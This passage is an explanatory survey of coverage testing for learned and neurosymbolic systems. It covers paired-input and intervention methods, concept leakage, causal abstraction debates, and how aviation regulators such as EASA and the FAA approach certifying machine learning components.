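Redundant conditions can also change the result. In ordinary logic, "A and A" means the same as "A", but if a = 0.6, the product version gives 0.36 for "A and A" and 0.6 for "A". Marconato and colleagues warn that soft logic can turn equivalent rules into different functions. Probabilistic logic avoids this by adding the probabilities of all combinations of condition values that satisfy the rule. It doesn't remove the threshold effect, because a·b·c is also the probability that three independent conditions all hold.

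### Testing the network and the rule together

Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* that existing methods were partly sufficient for testing the neural and symbolic parts separately. They called for frameworks designed to test the two together.

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*, have since built a fuzzer for such systems. A fuzzer generates large numbers of altered inputs in search of failures. This one starts with inputs that the system answers correctly and makes changes that should not affect the answer, such as small changes to the pixels of a handwritten digit. It uses five signals to choose which altered inputs to develop further:

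- how close the system is to a wrong answer;
- how uncertain the network is about the concepts;
- how far the system's internal values have moved;
- how badly the concepts violate the rules;
- how different the system's internal state is from those already explored.

Wen and colleagues tested nine combinations of system and task, including Sudoku and handwritten arithmetic. They gave every search method the same starting inputs and number of attempts, so the comparison is fairer than many of those for neural coverage. When they tuned the weights of the five signals to each combination, 16.17% of the altered inputs caused a wrong answer, compared with 6.06% for TensorFuzz, the best of five methods adapted from ordinary neural network fuzzing. After they grouped similar failures, the totals were 11,508 and 6,210, so the ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.9.

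The fuzzer counts only wrong final answers as failures, so it would not report the swap in the driving example. The swapped network can predict its concepts with high confidence and violate no rule, so few of the signals would reveal the problem. The altered inputs also can't supply independence pairs, because they all have the same correct answer as the original.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that neural coverage gives limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. They propose using a *symbolic world model*, an explicit record of the objects around a vehicle, their properties, and their relations in space and time, to measure which behavior the tests have covered. A tester could then look for a missing situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, instead of a missing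 combination of neuron signs. The paper is a research agenda, so the proposal still needs testing.

If the vehicle's own network fills in the world model and swaps two conditions, the coverage score will be computed from the swapped values. A scene recorded as "pedestrian, no red light" may contain a red light and no pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues warn against treating the world model as unquestionable truth. Coverage would be more reliable if the tester took the true contents of each scene from a simulator or human labels and compared them with the system's record.

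MC/DC could include the same comparison. For each concept, the tester would need two inputs that differ only in that concept. The output labelled with that concept and the decision would both have to change correctly, while the other concept outputs stayed the same. The swapped network would fail because adding a pedestrian changes its "red light" output.

If a rule's strict tests reach the minimum, this would require concept labels for only n + 1 inputs, far fewer than a training set needs. The inputs may be hard to produce, since adding a pedestrian to a picture can hide the traffic light. A successful pair also confirms the concept's meaning only in that scene. A network that classifies any upright figure as a pedestrian would pass with a picture of an adult but might miss a child on a sled.

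## Experiments that change one condition at a time in a learned model

Adding a pedestrian to a picture is one way to vary a condition that has no line of code of its own. Experimenters can also overwrite a concept that the network has predicted, or copy internal activations from one input's run into another's. Each method tries to produce an independence pair, and each can go wrong in its own way:

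| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | What may slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs | One property of the input | The rest of the input and the whole model | Another property changes too, or the model reacts to the new wording |
| Setting a concept | One predicted concept | The other predicted concepts | The old value carried extra information, which the change erases |
| Swapping activations | Part of one layer | The rest of that layer and all the weights | The model doesn't normally use that part for the condition |

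### Pairs of inputs that differ in one property

Testing a model with paired inputs requires no access to its internals. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a *contrast set* as a group of labeled examples close to one original example. For the loan rule, a contrast set could be an application with a recent default and an otherwise identical one without. A model is *consistent* on the set only if it classifies every example correctly.

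Consistency is harder to achieve than accuracy. If the two applications have different correct answers, a model that ignores defaults gives both the same answer, so it gets only one right. Over many such pairs, its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero. If nothing else differs between the two applications, a consistent pair with different answers also shows that the condition affects the outcome correctly, which coverage alone can't show.

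Changing one condition in a text often changes something else too. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) describes tests of language models acting as judges. The researchers find the sentences in real court documents that state a particular fact, such as a person's gender, and replace only that fact. They give the model each version separately, so it can't compare them. But a detail elsewhere in the document, such as a period of maternity leave, could still suggest the original fact.

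### Language models and written policies

Several experiments from 2026 test whether language models apply the conditions of a written policy they are given. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HOLogicBench*, wrote problems about legal and expense rules and used a proof checker to confirm the right answers. For 250 cases, they made a *decisive* edit, which changes a single fact and the correct answer, and a *control* edit, which changes a single fact but leaves the correct answer the same.

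| | MiniMax-M3, thinking | MiniMax-M3, not thinking | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case correct | 58.4% | 56.4% | 54.8% |
| Wrong after the decisive edit, if the original was correct | 13.0% | 24.1% | 13.1% |
| Answer changed or missing after the control edit | 23.6% | 34.0% | 22.8% |
| All three versions correct | 47.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The control edits matter as much as the decisive ones because a model that changes its answer after a quarter of irrelevant edits will sometimes change it after a relevant edit by chance. The second and third rows aren't directly comparable, though, because the third includes cases the model initially got wrong, where its answers are probably less stable.

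*Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) reports on a model trained on pairs of situations that differ in exactly one condition, such as whether an exception applies. On rules it had not seen, the model judged both situations in a pair correctly 98.7% of the time, compared with 30% for the version without this training. The paper does not call this rule-following, because the model may have learned common patterns of facts and actions without using the rule it was given. To find out, a tester would have to keep the facts fixed and change only the rule.

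*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) keeps the facts of a human rights case the same and asks the model about either Article 8 of the European Convention (private and family life) or Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). If the verdict stays the same, the model may have ignored the article, or the correct verdict may be the same under both articles. The clearest evidence therefore comes from cases where the two correct verdicts differ. MC/DC has the same restriction, since a pair of tests can show that a condition matters only when the other conditions have values that allow it to change the outcome.

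A language model that grades other models' answers also applies written conditions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one small model wrote two replies to each of 500 health conversations, one meant to satisfy a grading criterion and one meant to violate it. A second small model, Qwen2.5-7B, graded both. Its verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. Some of the failures may come from the first model, since a reply meant to violate the criterion may not do so, although the team checked the replies.

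A policy's wording can also affect the verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a model that judged an action unsafe when the policy used "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from". The paper suggests that the model had memorized which verdicts go with which phrases, but one reversal is weak evidence for this because it could also be random. The paper separates such unreasonable reversals from expected ones, such as when a borderline marketing email is unsafe under a strict policy and safe under a lenient one.

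A model can drop a condition and still fit all the available examples. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), two language models changed a decision rule's weights to match one party's records. Both left out the same term, which concerned heritage. Their versions fitted every record but made 1,575 errors across the full range of inputs. If those versions ignored heritage altogether, the records can't have contained an independence pair for it.

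Large policy tests don't always vary one condition at a time. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, the newest of them GPT-5, on policies for eight imaginary organizations. The models handled about 98% of plainly permitted requests correctly but refused only 13–40% of plainly prohibited ones. Because the two groups of requests differ in many ways, we can't tell from these scores which condition the models missed when they failed to refuse.

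### When no pair should change the outcome

Some conditions should have no independence pair. A lender, for example, may want income, but not race, to affect the decision. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a tool that searches for unwanted pairs. It generates a random applicant, changes only the characteristic in question, and runs the software on both versions. The *causal discrimination score* is the share of applicants for whom at least one such change alters the decision. For a characteristic with two values, this is the share of applicants for whom its Boolean difference is true.

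Themis doesn't need an oracle to determine whether an applicant deserves the loan, because both versions of the applicant should get the same answer.

Comparing groups' approval rates can miss discrimination. Galhotra and colleagues imagine software that approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but savings matter only for green applicants. Changing an applicant's color would therefore alter many decisions.

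If older applicants tend to have more savings, software that considers only savings will approve them more often, but changing an applicant's age alone will never alter the decision. Age therefore has a causal score of zero. A score of zero rules out direct use of a characteristic, but the software may still use something closely related to it.

Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 versions of financial software, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. Techniques meant to remove discrimination often failed, in the worst case for 98% of the inputs in one part of the range. Themis draws applicants at random from all the combinations that the user's description allows, so some may be people who couldn't exist. It can also score a sample closer to real customers, but such a sample may hide discrimination against unusual applicants.

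### Flip rates and repeated runs

If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a tester can prove that its decision depends on a condition by changing only that condition and seeing the decision flip once. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so the decision can flip even when the input stays the same. If a model approves an application in 90% of runs, two runs of that application will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If a tester changes a condition that has no effect, the decision will still differ in 18% of pairs.

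The *flip rate*, the share of pairs with different outcomes, is informative only when compared with the rate at which repeated runs of the same input disagree. Let p be the chance of approval before the change and q the chance after it. If the runs are independent, the two versions disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Repeated runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first version and 2q(1 − q) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two from the flip rate's expected value leaves (p − q)².

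A condition adds the square of its effect on the approval probability to the flip rate, so flip rates are poor at revealing small effects. A recent default that lowers the chance of approval from 90% to 10% adds 64 percentage points to the flip rate, but one that lowers it from 90% to 80% adds only one point. A tester would therefore do better to run each version many times and compare the approval rates directly.

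*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) applies a similar check to the wording of the inputs. The researchers wrote the same scenarios in Korean and English to see whether language affected a model's accuracy. They also reworded each scenario in Korean to measure how much rewording alone changed the accuracy. They had decided in advance to report a language effect only if it was at least twice this baseline, and the effect on the 286 scenarios they compared was smaller than that.

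Discrimination testing has the opposite problem of interpreting a result with no flips. Themis calculates its margin of error as

z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ r)

where r is the number of applicants tested, p is now the share whose decision changed, and z is about 1.96 for 95% confidence. If no decision changed, p is 0 and so is the margin, however few applicants the tool has tried.

If no pairs flip, we can still calculate the highest flip rate that could plausibly have produced that result. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 independent pairs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Seeing none therefore puts the rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs with no flips.

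This applies only to the kinds of cases the tester drew the pairs from. Three hundred rewordings of ten applications are not 300 independent pairs. A rate below 1% may also still be above zero. For example, 300 random pairs would almost certainly miss the effect of any one condition in the 20-condition "and" rule.

### Setting a concept by hand

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts, such as "red wing" and "hooked beak", and then uses them to predict an answer, such as a bird's species. The second stage is usually learned as well. A user can overwrite one predicted concept and see whether the answer changes. The other concepts stay unchanged, which is hard to guarantee when comparing two photographs.

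However, the predicted concepts are usually numbers, which can encode more than whether a concept is present. Suppose two species both have red wings, but the network gives "red wing" a value of 0.9 for the first and 0.7 for the second. If the second stage tells the species apart with a threshold of 0.8, setting the value to 1 changes the prediction from the second species to the first, even though the concept was already true.

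This is an example of *leakage*, in which a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) identifies two sources of this extra information, the final answer (as in this example) and the other concepts. A tester can check for leakage by setting a concept to 1 only when it is true and the network already rates it as true. If the answers change, they depend on something in the network's values besides whether each concept is true.

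One remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the second stage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this rounding as an improvised limit on the information that gets through. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of the extra information. It followed the expected trends on artificial data, where they controlled the leakage, but they leave its use on real datasets to future work.

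### Corrections that make predictions worse

If the named concepts don't contain everything needed for the answer, developers sometimes deliberately allow leakage by adding a side channel that passes other information to the second stage. In such a model, correcting a concept by hand can make the answer worse.

Suppose the side channel signals when the network has misread a concept, and the second stage then reverses that concept, so all the answers are correct. If a user fixes a misread concept, the side channel still signals a mistake, so the second stage reverses the corrected value and gets the answer wrong.

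Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that such harm can be arbitrarily large. It can occur even in models that come as close as one likes to meeting two conditions that earlier work proposed for harmless leakage: the side channel holds all the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and information about each concept stays in that concept's own output.

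They also trained models on pictures of 200 bird species, using 50 concepts at a time, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. One group of models had extra training to perform well once a user had corrected every concept. Correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average error in these models, but in 91.2% of the orders, the error rose above its starting level after at least one correction.

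That percentage overstates the harm because it counts any increase, however small. The average increase at the worst step was 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm from correcting every concept in models without the extra training. Penalizing harmful steps during training reduced the average to 0.0004 and the share of affected orders to 51.4%.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), however, finds that several leaky models respond to corrections at least as well as models with very little leakage. Some of these leaky models represent each concept as a list of numbers and correct it by swapping in a different list, which preserves the leaked information. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained with a penalty on extra information became steadily more accurate as users corrected more concepts. But those users corrected whole groups of related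 concepts at once, so the experiment skipped many of the intermediate steps that Verghese and colleagues found harmful.

If correcting a concept makes the model's answer worse, the answer must depend on that concept's value. But the dependence may appear only in combinations that the model never produces on its own, such as a corrected concept alongside an uncorrected side channel. Changing only one of two closely related concepts causes the same problem, as do coupled conditions in ordinary code.

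### Concepts that respond to the wrong part of the input

Setting a concept by hand can't show whether the network took the concept from the right part of the picture, nor can it reveal a reasoning shortcut. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) argues that a concept should depend only on the region of the input where it appears, so "red wing" should depend only on the wing. If the "red wing" output changes when someone edits the tail, it is probably responding to the species as a whole.

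The paper reports that concept outputs can respond to irrelevant regions even when the training data does not link features such as wings and tails. A tester can check for this problem, as for discrimination, by changing only what lies outside the relevant region and seeing whether the concept output stays the same. An unchanged output would not prove that the concept means what its name suggests, because the network could still be using the wrong feature of the wing.

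### Swapping activations between inputs

Most networks have no outputs named after concepts, so experimenters have to look for conditions among the activations. Suppose a network has learned the loan rule, and we suspect that it first works out whether an applicant can pay (high income or a guarantor) and then checks for a default. An *interchange intervention* tests this in four steps:

1. Choose the part of a layer that may hold "can pay".
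2. Run the network on applicant TFF, who has a high income but also a recent default, and record the activations in that part.
3. Run it on applicant FFT, who has neither a high income nor a guarantor but no default. Replace the same part with the recorded activations and let the network finish.
4. Make the same replacement in the written rule and compare the results.

Under the rule, changing "can pay" to true while "no default" stays true results in approval. Without the swap, the network rejects both applicants. If it approves after the swap, the copied part can't hold only the final decision, which was "reject" in both runs.

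*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the written algorithm agree. If they always agree, researchers call the algorithm a *causal abstraction* of the network. Swaps can reveal differences that ordinary tests miss. In an example from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a network is right on all four combinations of two conditions but has an interchange intervention accuracy of only 81.25%.

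Even that score can be uninformative. The loan rule has eight possible inputs, so there are 64 ordered pairs for a swap, and swapping "can pay" should change the decision in only 12 of them. If the experimenter picked a part of the network that had no effect, the network would still agree with the rule in the other 52 pairs, or 81.25% of them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this problem by counting only swaps that should change the output.

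Researchers have also used swaps to study language models that follow an if-then rule in their instructions. *Test, then Route* (2026) locates the condition at layer 23 of Qwen3-8B in all six languages tested, but swaps reliably redirect the answer only from layer 30 onward. In the smaller Gemma-3-4B, the two layers are the same, so the method doesn't separate checking the condition from choosing the answer there.

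### A map for any algorithm

Networks often spread a condition over many neurons that also have other functions, so experimenters train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a list of numbers. They swap some of those numbers, convert the list back into activations, and run the rest of the network. Training adjusts the map so that the results match the algorithm as often as possible. A good match may therefore result more from the map than from the network.

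Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the network is large enough, that different inputs produce different activations in each layer, and that each layer can lead to every possible output. Such a map can act as a lookup table that identifies the two inputs in a swap and supplies activations that lead to the required answer.

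In experiments, Sutter and colleagues could match an algorithm even to a network that did not perform the task, provided the map was complex enough. They matched an untrained network, with more than 80% accuracy, to an algorithm that checks whether two pairs of objects are both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. They also matched language models with random weights perfectly to an algorithm that picks out who receives something in a sentence about two people. Maps that could only rotate the activations came close to a perfect match only after the language model had finished training.

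Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless, because the maps it guarantees are contrived and can be very hard to find. For example, accuracy for one algorithm in the experiments stayed around 50% with every kind of map.

They still accept that a network "implements" an algorithm under such a map, because the map would let someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they think a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new circumstances. If a network has learned a general way to check whether a price falls between two limits, the same internal variable should work for Canadian dollars and Turkish lira.

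This requirement is sensible, but testing on a few held-out examples isn't enough to meet it. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out examples, and random networks still scored well. The test inputs need to differ in kind from those used to find the map.

### False matches with simple maps

Another response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear functions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that these maps can also produce false matches. It uses a made-up rule that a man takes a singular verb and a woman takes a plural one, as in "the woman are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule, but it may have one internal direction that distinguishes men from women and another that controls the verb.

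A small calculation shows how a swap can connect them. Let the first number in an activation be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let the second be −0.5 for both, with the verb becoming plural if it rises above 0. An experimenter swaps not the first number alone but the position along a diagonal that mixes the two equally:

| | Gender number | Verb number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −0.5 | singular |
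| Woman | 1 | −0.5 | singular |
| Man, after the swap from woman | 0 | 0.5 | plural |

The verb number was the same in both sentences, but the swap raised it by 1. The experimenter might conclude that gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender that way. Sutter and colleagues found such a false match in Pythia-1b, a small language model, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

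They found a more plausible one in Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly adds two-digit numbers about 99% of the time. They tested the hypothesis that the model stores whether to carry a one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps often had the predicted effect. But when the researchers removed the part of the activations that the map had identified, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seemed to need it for addition. This isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

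The same approach could make the supposed carry change the answer by amounts other than ten. No correct method of addition would do that, so the successful swaps are weak evidence that the model uses a carry. Deliberately false rules like these are useful controls, because a search that confirms them could have confirmed the experimenter's own hypothesis just as easily.

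## How aviation certification treats coverage of learned components

Aviation authorities look for MC/DC in the most critical flight software, and they now have to decide what to look for when part of that software is a neural network. Engineers can still measure MC/DC on the code that runs the network, but a single test may be enough to reach 100% coverage.

### Full coverage from one input

The code for a basic network is mostly arithmetic inside loops. If the programmer writes the ReLU as an if-statement that checks whether a sum is above 0, MC/DC requires only that the check be true at least once and false at least once. A single input runs the check once for every neuron, and some sums will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so the first test covers the decision. It also covers the loops because each loop's condition stays true until the last neuron is processed and then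 becomes false.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also argue that the usual structural coverage measures don't distinguish good test sets from poor ones for neural networks, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A network with random weights would score as well as a trained one.

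Learned trees can have this problem too. A programmer might store the loan tree as a table of conditions and write a short loop that looks up one condition at a time and branches on the result. For an applicant with a low income, a guarantor and no default, the first condition is false, the next two are true, and the loop then ends at a leaf. Testing that one applicant achieves full MC/DC of the loop. If the programmer writes the same tree as nested if-statements, full coverage takes at least one applicant for each of the tree's five leaves.

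Writing a separate if-statement for every neuron would also make coverage harder to reach, because each neuron would have to be active in one test and inactive in another. This requirement is slightly stricter than neuron coverage with a threshold of 0, which has a poor record of predicting faults.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence about the data and the training as well as the code, an approach it calls *learning assurance* in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). The levels in the title describe how much a system does by itself. A level 1 system assists a person, and a level 2 system works alongside one. These levels are separate from the software levels A to D.

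Learning assurance follows a W-shaped process, which EASA (2021) credits to an earlier joint project with the company Daedalean. In outline:

1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component, including the conditions in which it has to work.
2. They collect and label data, then divide them into a training set, a validation set for use during training, and a test set.
3. They train the model and verify it with the test set.
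4. They convert the trained model into the version that will run on the aircraft, and verify that version with the test set too.
5. They integrate it into the larger system and verify the system's requirements.

Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. The W has a second descent because engineers train and verify the model before implementing it for the aircraft. They verify it again after implementation because conversion can change the model. For example, rounding the weights to save memory could push a score across a threshold and reverse a decision.

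EASA's objectives for planning, requirements and data contain no target for structural coverage, but they do require developers to specify how accurate the data must be, where they come from, how people label them, and how independent the training, validation and test sets are of one another. EASA expects to set stricter requirements for more critical components. In a low-criticality application, it may accept some overlap between the test set and the data used in training.

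Developers also have to show that the model will work on new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an objective that calls for measurable limits on how far performance could fall outside the development data, supported by both testing and theory. Testing alone gives only a weak limit. As with pairs that never flip, 3,000 cases without an error limit the error rate only to about 0.1%, and a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million error-free cases.

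Such a limit also applies only to the average over all cases. Suppose one combination of conditions occurs in one case out of 2,000 and the model always gets it wrong. Its overall error rate could then be as low as 0.05%, and 3,000 random cases would have a 22% chance of missing the combination. With MC/DC on a known rule, testers choose the combinations it needs instead of relying on random sampling to include them.

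Robustness tests, another part of learning assurance, check that the output stays acceptable after a small change that shouldn't matter, such as adding noise to an image. Like the searches for adversarial examples, they don't supply independence pairs. A model that gave the same answer to every input would pass any such test, so developers also need evidence of accuracy.

### Coverage of operating conditions

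EASA's data objectives come closest to a coverage measure when they address the conditions in which the component will operate. Developers list the relevant parameters and give each one a range. For a camera system, EASA suggests parameters such as brightness, contrast and the blur caused by vibration. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, and developers should identify combinations that can't occur, as testers must do with coupled conditions in MC/DC.

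EASA then asks whether the data are complete. One suggested method is to divide each parameter's range into sections, which together form a grid, and count the data points in each cell. With eight parameters and five sections each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as the number of combinations does in multiple condition coverage. MC/DC was meant to avoid this growth. Another method is to plot the data in two or three dimensions and look for clusters and empty spaces, though such a plot can hide gaps in the other dimensions.

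A full grid shows that the data include every combination of sections, but not that the model's output depends on any parameter. Test results can provide some evidence of that dependence. If two neighboring cells differ in one parameter and require different answers, a model that gets both right has probably responded to that parameter. This evidence is weaker than what a strict MC/DC pair would provide, because two photographs from neighboring cells will also differ in ways that the parameters don't describe.

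EASA concludes that developers have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and considerable expert judgment. Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA does not specify which tools and processes developers should use. A developer could presumably propose paired tests or a neural coverage measure as supporting evidence, but would have to persuade the agency that they were useful.

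### The software levels that need MC/DC

EUROCAE, Europe's standards body for aviation equipment, and SAE, the American engineering association, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. The supporting information and example applications are due in mid-2027.

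According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only software levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. Set beside the coverage objectives for ordinary flight software, that limit leaves out every level at which decision coverage or MC/DC applies:

| Software level | Coverage objectives for ordinary code | First edition of ED-324 |
|---|---|---|
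| A | Statement, decision, MC/DC | excluded |
| B | Statement, decision | excluded |
| C | Statement | included |
| D | none | included |

Bezzecchi and colleagues also quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept only applications whose learned components contain no level A or B items. The standard's first edition therefore won't have to settle what should replace MC/DC for a learned component, because that question arises only at level A, where the committee has not yet agreed on anything.

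The standard will not change the existing software rules. Once engineers turn a trained model into code, that code has to meet the same objectives as any other code at its level. At level C, those objectives include statement coverage, which can still reveal code that never runs.

The FAA, the American regulator, has a different concern, that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the properties the FAA wants developers to measure include the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, the completeness of the data, and *sensitivity*, meaning how much the output changes when an input changes. Sensitivity is the closest to MC/DC, since measuring it also means changing an input and comparing outputs. But a developer could report an average sensitivity without finding a case in which a particular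 input decides the result.

European law is also unfinished. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its replies in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says it expects evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

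The United States has no settled method for the more critical uses either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify applications such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

### A network that recommends cruising altitudes

The FAA has meanwhile worked through individual projects, beginning with uses in which an error would do little harm. One is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude to a pilot. In it, a small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at level D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision.

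Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the evidence that Collins gave the FAA:

- the network's design, its purpose and the conditions in which it should work;
- the origin and selection of the data, and the training procedure;
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with existing regulations and recorded the agreement in an approved *issue paper*, the FAA's usual document for resolving novel questions in a project. Bezzecchi and colleagues regard the project as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. That claim is slightly too strong, since agreeing on a method of compliance does not amount to approving the equipment, and Cofer works for Collins.

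Ordinary software at level D has no structural coverage objective, so this evidence did not replace MC/DC. The case shows what the FAA will accept for a low-risk function, and a level A function could need much more.

If the project's original algorithm is still available, it can serve as an oracle for any input, including one the tester invents. Most learned classifiers have no such oracle. If aircraft weight is an input, for example, a tester could change only the weight, run both the algorithm and the network before and after the change, and compare the two shifts in recommended altitude. This would test whether the network responds correctly to weight, which neither its code coverage nor its average error can establish.

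### Hand-written rules around a network

A network on an aircraft will normally run alongside ordinary code. EASA expects developers to monitor whether the network is within its operating conditions and to detect inputs unlike its training data. A programmer might therefore write a rule that displays the network's suggestion if the sensor readings are within range (A), the detector finds no unfamiliar input (B), and the pilot has not switched the function off (C).

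MC/DC applies to this rule as it would to any other. The tests TTT, FTT, TFT and TTF contain a strict pair for each condition, and the suggestion should appear only for TTT. EASA separates the two kinds of work in the same way, using the W-shaped process for learned components alongside the ordinary V-shaped process for everything else.

The division is less clear if the detector is also a learned model. As with the driving rule, setting B by hand tests only the rule, so the detector needs separate tests with real or simulated images. Those tests may be hard to arrange, because the detector may also flag a reading far out of range as unfamiliar. A and B would then become false together, and there might be no test in which only A is false.

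Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not let developers treat the network as less critical simply because it is part of a larger system, and that it expects the network to meet the full requirements of its assigned level.

Some developers are avoiding the problem by using fewer learned components. EASA observed in 2024 that aviation's safety standards were leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based AI, whose logic people write explicitly. MC/DC can apply directly to the conditions and decisions in such rules. EASA's guidance then covered only machine learning. A draft of the next edition, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning.
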